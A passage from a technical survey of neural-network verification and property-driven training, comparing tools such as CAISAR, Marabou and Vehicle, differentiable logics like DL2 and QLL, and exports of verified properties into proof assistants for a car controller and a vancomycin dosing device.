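Marabou's command-line program failed on all ten edited networks because it does not support the Concat operator, which the editing always uses. On the normalised versions, it proved $\phi_4$ in 44 seconds and $\phi_6$ in 558 seconds, but timed out on $\phi_3$ and $\phi_7$. It also crashed on the normalised $\phi_1$, and the lack of Concat support does not explain that crash.

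maraboupy supports more operators, but its results are worse than a failure. It reported counterexamples to $\phi_4$, $\phi_5$ and $\phi_9$ in the original units, although these properties hold. The published table contains a fourth case that the discussion passes over, $\phi_{10}$. nnenum proved all four in the same units. maraboupy timed out on the remaining six, so it did not give one correct answer about an edited network.

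The fault seems to lie mainly with maraboupy, not with CAISAR's editing. maraboupy also reported a counterexample to the normalised version of $\phi_{10}$, which Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved. It warned about declining numerical accuracy during that run. Alberti and colleagues suggest that mismatched precision may be the cause, since CAISAR writes specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. They reported the discrepancy between the two Marabou interfaces to Marabou's developers.

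A user running only maraboupy would have had four false alarms. Running several tools on one specification exposed them, which supports CAISAR's central idea. Running the network on the reported counterexample to see whether it breaks the property takes even less work.

### Where the extra time comes from

The slowdown comes partly from how CAISAR builds the new nodes. Verifiers work best on large tensors, but CAISAR splits the input into separate numbers, processes each in its own nodes and joins them again. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge this overhead.

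For normalisation, the extra nodes are avoidable. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight $w$ and adds a constant $b$. If the input is a normalised measurement $p$, then

$$w\cdot\frac{p-\text{mean}}{\text{range}}+b=\frac{w}{\text{range}}\,p+\left(b-\frac{w\cdot\text{mean}}{\text{range}}\right)$$

The right side is again a weight times the input plus a constant, so changing these two numbers in every first-layer neuron gives a network that accepts inputs in the original units and is no larger than before. Marabou's normalisation option adjusts the parameters in this way. CAISAR's method is more general, since it also handles several networks and sums of inputs and outputs, but on ACAS Xu it leaves PyRAT with four fewer proofs. The experiment did not include a version with adjusted weights, so we don't know how many of those four proofs it would recover.

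### Support vector machines as networks

CAISAR can turn a support vector machine into an NIR graph too. To choose between two classes, such a machine compares the input $x$ with stored training examples called support vectors and computes

$$i+\sum_{j} c_j\,k(x,S_j)-\sum_{j} d_j\,k(x,T_j)$$

Here the $S_j$ are support vectors from the first class and the $T_j$ are support vectors from the second, $k$ measures how closely $x$ matches each one, and training sets the numbers $c_j$, $d_j$ and $i$. The machine assigns $x$ to the first class if the result is positive and to the second if it is negative. With ten classes, it makes this comparison for each of the 45 pairs and outputs the class chosen most often.

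All of this fits into a graph of tensor operations. The first nodes multiply the input by all the support vectors at once and, for some machines, apply a non-linear function. The next nodes compute the sum for every pair of classes, a Sign node reduces each sum to a win or a loss, and the last layer counts the wins. According to the release notes by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, this translation has made it possible to use all of CAISAR's verifiers on support vector machines since version 4.0, released in June 2025.

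Alberti and colleagues checked the robustness of a support vector machine for handwritten digits on ten images, once with SAVer and once with PyRAT through CAISAR. Both tools found it robust on the same eight images and not robust on the other two. SAVer took 45 milliseconds on average and PyRAT about 20 seconds, roughly 450 times as long. Ten images are a small sample, but agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the translation is correct. SAVer checks only robustness and no longer appears to have active developers, so a slower, more general method still has some value.

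### Properties of two networks

The results are much weaker when a specification involves several networks. In one specification, a network receives a slightly altered example from a dataset and passes its output to a second network, which must choose class 1. Alberti and colleagues gave each tool an hour. nnenum and PyRAT timed out, and maraboupy returned "invalid", probably because it had found a counterexample.

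That answer is weak evidence, given maraboupy's record on the aircraft properties. It may still be correct, because the published specification requires class 1 for every example, regardless of its label. If the dataset contains examples of other classes, an accurate pair of networks should violate the property.

Every tool timed out on the other specification, the earlier 0.125 comparison of two networks. So CAISAR can translate such properties, but no experiment has yet produced a proof of one.

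### Does graph editing close the embedding gap?

The two teams disagree over whether CAISAR closes the embedding gap partly because of timing. In their 2025 paper on Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues cite only the 2022 CAISAR paper, which does not describe graph editing. Graph editing arrived in version 2.0, in June 2024, along with explicit normalisation functions for ACAS Xu, according to the release notes.

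Daggitt and colleagues also define the gap more broadly. Even on their definition, graph editing covers more than the criticism suggests. The edited network computes $u\circ f\circ e$, so the verifier checks $\Phi$ directly. If CAISAR has built the graph correctly, there is no need for a separate network property $\Xi$ or a linking lemma. Cordeiro and colleagues ask that users be able to write $e$ and $u$ in the specification and that a compiler produce the queries, which CAISAR does for simple arithmetic. Yet in their comparison of tools they credit only Vehicle with addressing the gap, even though two of them are CAISAR developers.

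Discrete data remain a problem, because linear arithmetic has no natural way to represent a Yes/No answer or an embedding function that looks up values in a table. Vehicle has no clear advantage here, because its algorithm depends on equations its solver can handle.

The more important difference is that CAISAR cannot export a verified property to a proof assistant, so it doesn't help to verify a system that contains the network. Daggitt and colleagues made this point in 2026, when they restated their objection more precisely.

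Why3 has links to interactive provers, but they are of little use for networks. `read_model` and `@@` have no definition in WhyML, because CAISAR's interpretation gives them their meaning. A goal containing them would therefore give a proof assistant no information about the network. The proof assistant would need the verified property as an assumption and some connection to the verifier's result, and CAISAR supplies neither.

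An engineer might also use WhyML's contracts to prove that the car stays on the road. A Why3 proof about code that calls a function can assume the guarantees in that function's contract, so the engineer could write the car's control loop in WhyML and give the controller a contract that states $\Phi$. Nothing in CAISAR's design obviously prevents this, but the examples by Alberti and colleagues cover only properties of the models themselves.

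CAISAR's users also still have to write the training loss by hand.

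## How does the same specification become a training loss?

Vehicle's compiler can produce a training loss from the same specification it uses to produce the verifier's queries. A true-or-false result has no useful gradient for training, so the loss must be a number that shrinks as the network gets closer to satisfying `safe`. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a formula into such a number.

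### The rules of DL2

Fischer and colleagues published DL2, one of the first differentiable logics designed for neural networks, in 2019. It gives every formula a loss of zero or more, and zero means true. The loss of a comparison is the amount by which it fails:

$$[\![a\le b]\!]=\max(0,\ a-b)$$

The double brackets stand for "the loss of". If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the loss is 2. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication:

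$$[\![A\wedge B]\!]=[\![A]\!]+[\![B]\!]\qquad\qquad[\![A\vee B]\!]=[\![A]\!]\cdot[\![B]\!]$$

Since no loss is negative, the sum is zero only if both parts are zero, while the product is zero if either part is.

DL2 translates the strict inequality $a<b$ as "$a\le b$ and $a\ne b$", where the second part adds a fixed penalty when $a=b$. This keeps the logic correct but hardly affects training, because the penalty applies only at equality and has no slope. DL2 has no rule for "not", so it moves negation inwards to the comparisons, as Vehicle does for queries. For example, "not $a\le b$" becomes $b<a$.

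The rule for "or" multiplies the losses of the alternatives, so the gradient can be very small even when every alternative fails. The aircraft property $\phi_3$ requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so at least one of the four turns must score lower. If all four score 0.1 higher, each comparison has a loss of 0.1, and their product is only 0.0001. Lowering one turn's score slightly then reduces the product by only a thousandth as much. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, expect many such properties for controllers, because engineers usually want to forbid an unsafe action and leave the controller free to choose among the others.

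### A fuzzy logic for comparison

Fuzzy logics, which are older than DL2, give each formula a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Training is meant to increase this value. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two truth values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

Gödel's "and" takes the smaller of two truth values, so conditions at 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.2. Raising the first to 0.95 doesn't change the result, so training works only on the second condition until its value reaches that of the first. DL2 instead adds up the losses of the failing conditions, so progress on any of them lowers the total. An "and" is called shadow-lifting if progress on either condition improves the result.

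One drawback of DL2 is that it counts a condition's loss twice if the specification states the condition twice, while Gödel's minimum stays the same. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can be shadow-lifting and also unaffected by both repetition and the grouping of its parts. Two specifications can therefore be logically equivalent, and get the same answer from a verifier, but train a network differently.

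According to the 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, Vehicle offers DL2 and four fuzzy logics: Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. The user chooses one by name without changing the specification.

### Splitting the specification

Applying DL2 to the whole of `safe` would waste most of the effort. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the loss is zero for any reading beyond 3.25 metres, whatever the controller does, and the network would learn nothing from random points outside the limits. If the input is a picture and each of its 784 pixels may change by at most 0.1, a random picture falls within the limits at best about once in $10^{548}$ attempts.

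Vehicle therefore separates the conditions on the quantified variables from those on the network's behaviour by running its type checker again with different types. In the car specification, `safeInput` depends only on the readings, so it becomes the region where both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The compiler attaches this region to the `forall`. `safeOutput` depends on the controller, so the compiler turns it into arithmetic using the chosen logic. The result is a function that takes the network, along with any datasets and parameters, and returns a number measuring how false the property is.

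The loss can keep its readings in metres because it is an ordinary program. It can compute `normalise` and pass the result to the network, so the compiler has no equations to solve.

People can easily make mistakes when they define the region by hand. Flinkow and colleagues give a worked example for the aircraft property $\phi_2$, which has the same input conditions as $\phi_1$. The property covers intruders flying at no more than 60 feet per second, but the example lists 60 as a lower bound. Training on that region would use the fast intruders and leave out the slow ones that the property covers. They did not train on this example, so the error did not affect their results.

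Their own framework also restricts the region to boxes, with constant lower and upper bounds on each input. They had to simplify the drone properties they studied because the original versions made the bounds on one coordinate depend on another, which a box cannot express. The car's region is already a box.

### The car's loss at one pair of readings

Let $c$ be the current reading, $p$ the previous one and $y$ the controller's output. Apart from the penalty for exact equality, DL2 turns `safeOutput` into

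$$\text{loss}=\max(0,\ s-1.25)+\max(0,\ -1.25-s),\qquad s=y+2c-p$$

Suppose the readings are 2.0 and 1.0 metres, and the network receives the normalised values 0.75 and 0.625 and returns −1.5. Then $s=-1.5+4-1=1.5$, which exceeds the upper limit by 0.25. The second term is zero, so the loss is 0.25.

An output of −1.6 gives a loss of 0.15, so training adjusts the weights to make the output for these readings more negative. At −3, both $s$ and the loss are 0. At −4.5, the correction is too strong, and the second term raises the loss to 0.25.

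The loss is flat between the limits, so it does not push the output further inside once the output passes −1.75. The trained network may therefore satisfy the property with almost no margin. An engineer could declare the limit as a `@parameter` and set it to 1.2 for training and 1.25 for verification, which gives some margin without a second specification.

### "For all" becomes a search

The property covers infinitely many pairs of readings, and a program can compute the loss at only finitely many. Ideally, training would minimise the loss at the worst pair:

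$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{(c,p)\in R}\ \text{loss}(f_\theta,c,p)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $R$ for the region. For robustness, the method that Affeldt and colleagues describe in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) amounts to adversarial training.

Random sampling is the simplest way to look for points where the loss is high. The usual alternative, projected gradient descent, starts at some point and calculates how the loss changes with each input. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If that step leaves the region, it moves back to the edge, and then it repeats the process. In 2023 Daggitt and colleagues wrote that Vehicle performed such a search as part of training but did not yet offer it to users separately.

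The search may miss the worst point. For example, an untrained controller might return −1.5 for all readings. From readings of 2.0 and 1.0, the search raises the current reading and lowers the previous one until it reaches the corner (3.25, −3.25), where the loss is 7. The worst point is the opposite corner, (−3.25, 3.25), where the loss is 10, but the search would first have to lower the loss to get there. At (1.5, 1.5), $s$ is 0 and the loss is flat, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Programs reduce the problem by starting from many random points. Flinkow and colleagues used 30 starting points for pictures and 80 for the drone.

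A low training loss does not prove the property, because even a loss of exactly zero shows only that the property held at the points the program tried. Daggitt and colleagues say that training with Vehicle's losses does not guarantee that the network satisfies the specification, so the verifier still has to run. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers train the network further and run the verifier again.

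### What the user writes

The 2025 paper shows the Python code for training the car's controller. Without the lines that create the network, it looks like this:

```python
import vehicle_lang as vcl

loss_fn = vcl.load_loss_function(
    specification_path="controller-spec.vcl",
    property_name="safe",
    target=vcl.DifferentiableLogic.DL2,
)

for epoch in range(num_epochs):
    with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
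        loss = loss_fn(controller=model)
    grads = tape.gradient(loss, model.trainable_weights)
    optimizer.apply_gradients(zip(grads, model.trainable_weights))
```

Only the import, the call to `load_loss_function` and the name `controller` are specific to Vehicle. The name links the Python model to the `@network` declaration. The loop is standard TensorFlow code. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues give PyTorch as the library for training, and the loop would look different there. They don't say whether TensorFlow still works, and they don't describe the details of the training backend.

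This loop trains on the specification alone, which is rarely enough. A network that gives the same answer for every picture satisfies standard robustness perfectly. Engineers therefore usually add the specification's loss to the ordinary loss on example data:

$$\lambda\cdot\text{loss on the data}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{loss of the specification}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is hard to choose because the two losses may have very different sizes. Flinkow and colleagues use an existing algorithm, GradNorm, to adjust the balance during training. Users can also train on data first and apply the specification's loss afterwards.

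### What training achieves before verification

Flinkow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits for standard robustness, with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\delta=0.05$. Without the specification's loss, the network classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, but a search found violations of the property on all but 0.5% of them. With DL2, the search found no violation on 92.4% of the digits, and accuracy fell to 97.0%. With a fuzzy logic, the search found no violation on a similar share, but accuracy fell to 86.3%.

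Flinkow and colleagues also trained a controller for a gliding drone, whose output must lie between 0.181 and 0.193. One property required the output to change smoothly while the drone is close to its intended path. The share of cases in which the search found no violation rose from zero to 72% with DL2 and 94% with a fuzzy logic, but the typical error grew from about 3% of the output's range to 15% with DL2 and 18% with the fuzzy logic. They ran no verifier in this work, so the search may have missed violations in some of these cases.

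### Training first, then verifying

A later experiment suggests that searches can miss many violations. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks with several logics, searched for violations, and then ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random subset of the test pictures, with a limit of 30 seconds per picture. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. QLL is the logic they introduce, and "clothing or footwear" means that the network must not confuse an item of clothing with a shoe. The last two properties concern handwritten digits.

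| Property | Logic | Accuracy | Search found no violation | Marabou proved it | Marabou undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing or footwear, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | none | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Strong classification robustness, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | none | 97.6 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
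| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Classification robustness, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | none | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The search results alone would have been badly misleading. With DL2, the search found no violation of strong classification robustness on any test picture, but Marabou disproved the property for almost half of the pictures it checked. With Gödel logic, the search found no violation of ordinary classification robustness for 94.7% of the pictures, but Marabou proved it for none.

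The flat part of the loss offers one explanation. DL2 and the fuzzy logics give no slope once a property holds at a point, so a search that starts there cannot tell which way a violation lies. QLL uses the whole range from minus to plus infinity, and a negative value means that the property holds with room to spare. It scores $a\le b$ as $a-b$ without cutting the result off at zero, and replaces "and" with a smooth version of the maximum:

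$$[\![A\wedge B]\!]=\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(e^{k[\![A]\!]}+e^{k[\![B]\!]}\right)$$

Larger values of $k$ bring this closer to the true maximum. Suppose the car's readings are 1.75 and 1.5 metres and the output is −1.5, so $s$ is 0.5. DL2 gives a loss of 0 with no slope. QLL with $k=5$, the setting used in the table, gives about −0.75, and its slope still points towards the upper limit.

QLL's advantage over DL2 is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative, given the size of the networks and datasets. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for QLL's 46.0%. On strong classification robustness, an older logic from temporal reasoning exactly matched QLL, because the two logics treat comparisons alike and the property contains no "and" or "or". In a fourth test, on pictures of dice, QLL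 again came first, but Marabou proved the property for only 14.7% of the pictures.

The experiment also does not test Vehicle's use of a single specification for both training and verification. The losses came from a separate PyTorch framework, in which users write the property in Python, while the verification queries came from a Vehicle specification. The formula was the same, but somebody had to write it twice, and a mismatch between the two versions could explain part of the gap between search and proof.

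### Generating the loss from Isabelle/HOL

The specification can also start in a proof assistant. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) defined a specification language and its loss inside Isabelle/HOL, proved that the loss matches the logic, and generated the training code from those definitions.

Their language is linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is a table with one column for each time step, containing measurements such as a robot's coordinates. Besides "and" and "or", the logic has the time operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". "Always A" means that A holds at every remaining step, and "eventually A" means that it holds at one or more of them. For example, the logic can express the property that a car stays within 3 metres of the centre line for the next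 50 steps.

The loss uses a smooth maximum for "and":

$$\max{}_\gamma(a,b)=\gamma\ln\!\left(e^{a/\gamma}+e^{b/\gamma}\right)$$

This is the same formula as in QLL, with $\gamma=1/k$. "Or" uses a smooth minimum. "Always" takes the smooth maximum of the losses at all remaining steps, so the worst step dominates, and "eventually" takes their smooth minimum. For $a\le b$, the loss is the smooth maximum of $a-b$ and 0.

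Chevallier and colleagues proved that as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, the loss tends to zero exactly when the constraint is true. Training needs a positive $\gamma$ because the ordinary maximum has no well-defined slope where its two arguments are equal. With a positive $\gamma$, this equivalence holds only approximately. For example, when $\gamma=0.1$, combining two conditions that each have a loss of 0 gives a loss of about 0.07.

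They also proved that their formula for the slope of the loss is correct for every operator. Isabelle/HOL then translates the functions for the loss and its slope into the programming language OCaml, and PyTorch calls both. PyTorch normally computes slopes itself, but it cannot do so for code in another language. Writing the slope by hand for an operator like "until" could easily introduce mistakes.

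These proofs concern exact real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited range. If $a$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the formula above requires computing $e^{1000}$, which is too large for the usual format. Chevallier and colleagues therefore wrote a second formula in Isabelle/HOL, proved it equal to the first, and generated the code from it. The version they printed factors out the smaller of the two numbers, so with the same $\gamma$, arguments of 0 and 8 still produce $e^{800}$, which overflows. Factoring out the larger number would avoid this. The proof doesn't reveal the problem because both versions are correct for real numbers.

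Chevallier and colleagues optimised a path of 50 points from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4). With only that constraint, the path sped up and jumped across the disc between two time steps. No point lay inside the disc, so the loss was zero and the specification held, although the path was meant to go around. After they added limits on speed and acceleration, the path curved widely around the disc. The specification still covers only the points, so at the speed limit of 0.15 per step, a straight step between two permitted points could cut about 0.034 into the disc.

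In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues argue against building Vehicle inside a proof assistant, partly because they know of none that can interface with libraries such as PyTorch. Chevallier and colleagues built a pipeline that comes close to doing this, but it connects through generated code, not from within Isabelle/HOL. Their pipeline verifies the loss but not the trained network, and it produces no queries for a verifier. Vehicle covers both training and verification, and its developers have separately proved in Agda that its losses and queries agree.

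## How does a verified network enter a proof about a whole system?

If Marabou finds no solution to either of the car's two queries, it has proved a property of one particular ONNX file. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on the wind, the sensor and the width of the road, which Marabou cannot represent. Engineers model these in a proof assistant, so they need the network's property there too, and Vehicle's third backend exports it.

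### What Vehicle exports

Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, an online tutorial, shows the two commands that an engineer runs. `vehicle verify` calls Marabou and saves the outcome on disk. `vehicle export` reads this stored result and writes an Agda file. For the car, the central lines of that file look like this in the 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues:

```
postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

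abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record
    { cache = "examples/windController/verificationResult" }
```

The keyword `postulate` introduces `controller` as a function without a definition. The function takes two numbers and returns one, but Agda cannot compute any of its outputs. `safe` is the solution property $\Phi$ for this function. Agda normally requires a proof here, but the file instead uses `checkSpecification`, a macro, which is a small program that Agda runs while checking the file. The macro calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and reports whether the property holds. `abstract` hides this step, so other proofs can use the statement but cannot depend on how Vehicle established it.

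The exported `controller` is the bare network $f$, and the file also contains a translation of `normalise`, so `SafeOutput` describes `controller (normalise x)`. An engineer who models the car in Agda has to call `normalise` as well. Otherwise `safe` would not apply to the controller in the model, and Agda would reject the proof. Vehicle's own type checker does not catch a forgotten normalisation, so this adds a useful check, although it only guarantees that the model and the specification agree.

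### The stored result and its file hash

Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute. Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2022 that Marabou took about 20 seconds to prove the car's two queries on a mid-range laptop. Large networks can take hours or days. Vehicle therefore runs Marabou only when the user asks, and the macro just reads the saved result.

A saved outcome can go out of date when engineers retrain a network. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main challenge for the export. Vehicle therefore saves the location and hash of every network and dataset with the outcome. A hash is a short code computed from the whole contents of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. When Agda runs the macro, Vehicle recomputes the hashes and compares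 them with the saved ones. If someone has retrained the controller and saved it under the same name, the comparison fails, and so does the proof that the car stays on the road, until someone runs Marabou again.

This protection has two known gaps in Agda. According to Vehicle's current manual page, *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes, so a change to the network during a session can go unnoticed. The other gap, described in the 2022 paper, is that someone could edit the Agda file and replace the limit of 5/4 in `SafeOutput` with 1/2. Vehicle would still report a successful verification, and Agda would accept a stronger property that nobody had checked. Vehicle does save a hash of the generated Agda file, but an Agda macro cannot find out which file called it, so Vehicle has no file to compare with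 the hash.

### Finishing the car proof

The remaining step is to prove the system lemma, that any controller $h$ that satisfies $\Phi$ keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues outline the proof and publish the full Agda version separately. The algebra is short enough to do by hand.

The useful quantity is the position that the car would reach at the next step if the wind did not change:

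$$q_t=z_t+v_t+w_t$$

The wind changes by $d_t$, so the actual next position is

$$z_{t+1}=q_t+d_t$$

and the car stays on the road if $q_t$ stays within 2 metres of the centre line. To see how the controller affects it, take the same quantity one step later and insert the new velocity:

$$q_{t+1}=z_{t+1}+v_t+h(r_{t+1},r_t)+w_{t+1}$$

The second state equation gives $v_t+w_{t+1}=z_{t+1}-z_t$, so

$$q_{t+1}=2z_{t+1}-z_t+h(r_{t+1},r_t)$$

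The controller doesn't know the true positions, only the readings. Each position is a reading minus its error, which gives

$$q_{t+1}=\underbrace{h(r_{t+1},r_t)+2r_{t+1}-r_t}_{\text{less than }1.25\text{ by }\Phi}\;-\;\underbrace{2b_t}_{\text{at most }0.5}\;+\;\underbrace{b_{t-1}}_{\text{at most }0.25}$$

The limits under the braces apply to the sizes of the terms, whatever their signs. Together they keep $q_{t+1}$ within 2 metres. The next change in the wind adds at most 1, so the following position is less than

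$$0.5+0.25+1.25+1=3$$

metres from the centre line, which is half the width of the road.

$\Phi$ applies only while both readings lie within 3.25 metres. This is guaranteed only while the car is on the road, which is what the proof is supposed to show. The proof avoids this circularity by induction. The claim for step $t$ is that the car is on the road, its latest reading is off by at most 0.25 metres, and $q_t$ is within 2 metres. At the start, wind, position, velocity and reading are all zero, so the claim holds. If it holds at step $t$, then the next position is within 3 metres and the next reading within 3.25, so $\Phi$ applies, and the calculation above shows that $q_{t+1}$ is within 2 metres. The claim therefore holds at step $t+1$.

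The argument does not depend on the value of $t$, so it holds at every step. Researchers call this an infinite-horizon guarantee. The claim has to include $q_t$, because a car that is on the road but moving sideways very fast will leave it at the next step.

The calculation also shows that a simple controller is enough for the car. The formula $h(x,y)=y-2x$ satisfies $\Phi$ with no error and would keep the car within 1.75 metres of the centre. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem is not very challenging and that their network, with more than 20,000 nodes, is much larger than necessary. They wanted to demonstrate scale, because recent formalisations in Rocq (then called Coq) had worked with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. The documentation of Imandra, an industrial reasoning system, includes a proof of the same 3-unit limit for the controller that Boyer, Green and Moore wrote by hand.

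The model also lets the car move sideways at any speed. If the wind strengthens by 1 at every step for a hundred steps, its speed reaches 100, and the car has to move against it at nearly the same speed. The proof allows this because it limits only the sum of the two speeds. Daggitt and colleagues accepted unlimited speeds for simplicity.

### Booleans and propositions

Vehicle has one type, `Bool`, for everything that can be true or false, while Agda and Rocq have two. A Boolean is a value that a program can compute, such as whether 3 is less than 5. A proposition is a statement that somebody may be able to prove, though there may be no program that decides it. `safe` must be a proposition because it covers infinitely many readings and Agda cannot compute `controller`. The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean because Agda has to evaluate it to choose a branch.

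A single function may have to work in both places. Daggitt and colleagues give this example in their 2026 paper:

```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

calc : Real -> Real
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

`calc` returns 0 for positive numbers and 1 for all others. `safe` requires the network's output to be below `calc`'s for at least one input. Both use `neg`, but Agda must be able to compute the result in `calc` and can't in `safe`.

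The compiler sorts this out by running its type checker again, as it does to find non-linear constraints. This time it replaces each `Bool` with an unknown that can stand for either a Boolean or a proposition. The definition of `neg` fits both, so the checker leaves the question open there. In `calc`, the `if` settles it in favour of a Boolean. In `safe`, the `forall` settles it in favour of a proposition. The compiler then writes two copies of the function into the Agda file:

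```
negBool : Bool → Bool
negBool b = not b

negProp : Set → Set
negProp b = ¬ b
```

In Agda, a proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs, so `Set`, the type of types, appears in the second copy. The export rejects a `forall` over real numbers inside the condition of an `if` because the two requirements then conflict.

In the 2022 version of Vehicle, users had to choose between two types, `Bool` and `Prop`. Daggitt and colleagues now hide the distinction because people who train networks may not know it. They prove on paper that the translation preserves the meaning of a specification, assuming that the type checker and the copying step are correct. In 2025 they acknowledged that their Agda proofs about losses and queries do not cover this backend.

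### Four proof assistants

Vehicle at first exported only to Agda. The 2026 paper adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Vehicle's developers proved the car's safety in all four. The table shows how much code each prover needed. Only Agda and Rocq have dependent types, which can record the size of a tensor.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent types | yes | yes | no | no |
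| Tensor library existed before | no | no | yes | no |
| Lines in the tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Other lines in the proof assistant | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Lines added to Vehicle's compiler | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Checks the stored result | yes | yes | no | no |

By comparison, the parts of Vehicle that deal with training and verification contain about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. Supporting another proof assistant takes little work because those parts stay the same.

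The four provers also differ in how they treat the network's property. In Rocq, according to Vehicle's manual, the property is by default an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. If the user supplies the stored result, the export produces a lemma instead, and a companion tool checks the file hashes as in Agda. In Imandra, the property is always an axiom. Users of Isabelle/HOL and Imandra must check for themselves that the exported file still matches the network.

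Isabelle/HOL uses a locale, a named block with fixed parameters and assumptions. The controller is a parameter, and `safe` is an assumption about it. A theorem proved inside the locale therefore holds for every controller with the property, as the system lemma requires. Nothing unproven enters Isabelle's global logic. If someone later defines a concrete network in Isabelle and proves that it satisfies the assumption, all the locale's theorems apply to it.

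The choice of proof assistant also limits which systems people can model. Agda's standard library lacks a standard definition of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports rational numbers instead. This is sound only if the network uses no functions with irrational outputs, such as tanh. Imandra has real numbers but lacks exponentials, logarithms and derivatives. Rocq's MathComp Analysis library has all of these, which made Rocq the natural choice for a system that changes continuously.

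An error in the exported Rocq file for the car shows why the last translation matters. As printed in the 2026 paper, its `normalise` lacks a pair of brackets and computes $x+4/8$ instead of $(x+4)/8$, so a reading of 1 metre becomes 1.5 instead of 0.625. Marabou verified nothing about the network at 1.5, so the axiom in this file has no support. The proof about the car would still succeed, because it treats `controller (normalise x)` as a single function and doesn't use the definition of either part. The Agda and Imandra versions have the division in the right place.

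### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car moves in steps, but many physical quantities change continuously. For the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues modelled a device that gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the next dose. The system property $\Psi$ requires the concentration to stay at or below a safe limit at all times, however many doses the device gives.

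The model treats the body as one container of volume $V_d$. Let $A$ be the amount of the drug that the body has not yet absorbed and $C$ the concentration in the blood. In the standard equations, both absorption and elimination are proportional to what is there:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-k_aA\qquad\qquad\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{k_a}{V_d}A-k_eC$$

The constants $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates of absorption and elimination. After a single dose $D$ at time zero, the solution is

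$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et}-e^{-k_at}\right)$$

The Rocq development starts from this formula. The concentration rises while the drug enters the blood, reaches a peak at time

$$t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}$$

and then decays towards zero. For several doses, the model adds up their separate concentrations.

The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration $c$ plus the peak of the new dose does not exceed the limit:

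$$c+C\big(f(x),\,t^*\big)\le C_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of five inputs, and $c$ is the first of them. In the exported file, $C_{\text{safe}}$ is 30, $V_d$ is 10, $k_a$ is 4.5 and $k_e$ is 3.5, so the peak rise in concentration from a dose is about 0.0415 times the dose. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give a dose of at most about 241.

The safety proof is by induction on the number of doses and assumes that doses are at least $t^*$ apart. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the device gives a new one at time $T$. Before $T$, the concentration is safe by the induction hypothesis. From $T$ on, the earlier doses together contribute no more than they did at $T$, and the new dose contributes no more than its own peak. The total concentration is therefore at most the left side of the network's property, so it stays below the limit. This proves safety for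 a treatment of any length. The same approach should work for other quantities that decay exponentially.

Neither tool could handle the whole property alone. The formula for the peak contains exponentials and a logarithm, which Marabou cannot compute. The specification therefore takes upper and lower bounds for the exponentials as parameters, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for $e^{-k_et^*}$, and always uses the less favourable one. Rocq then uses the CoqInterval library to prove that the bounds are correct. The complete Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines and uses some 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. It also required a new lemma about the derivative of the maximum of two functions, and this lemma is now part of MathComp Analysis.

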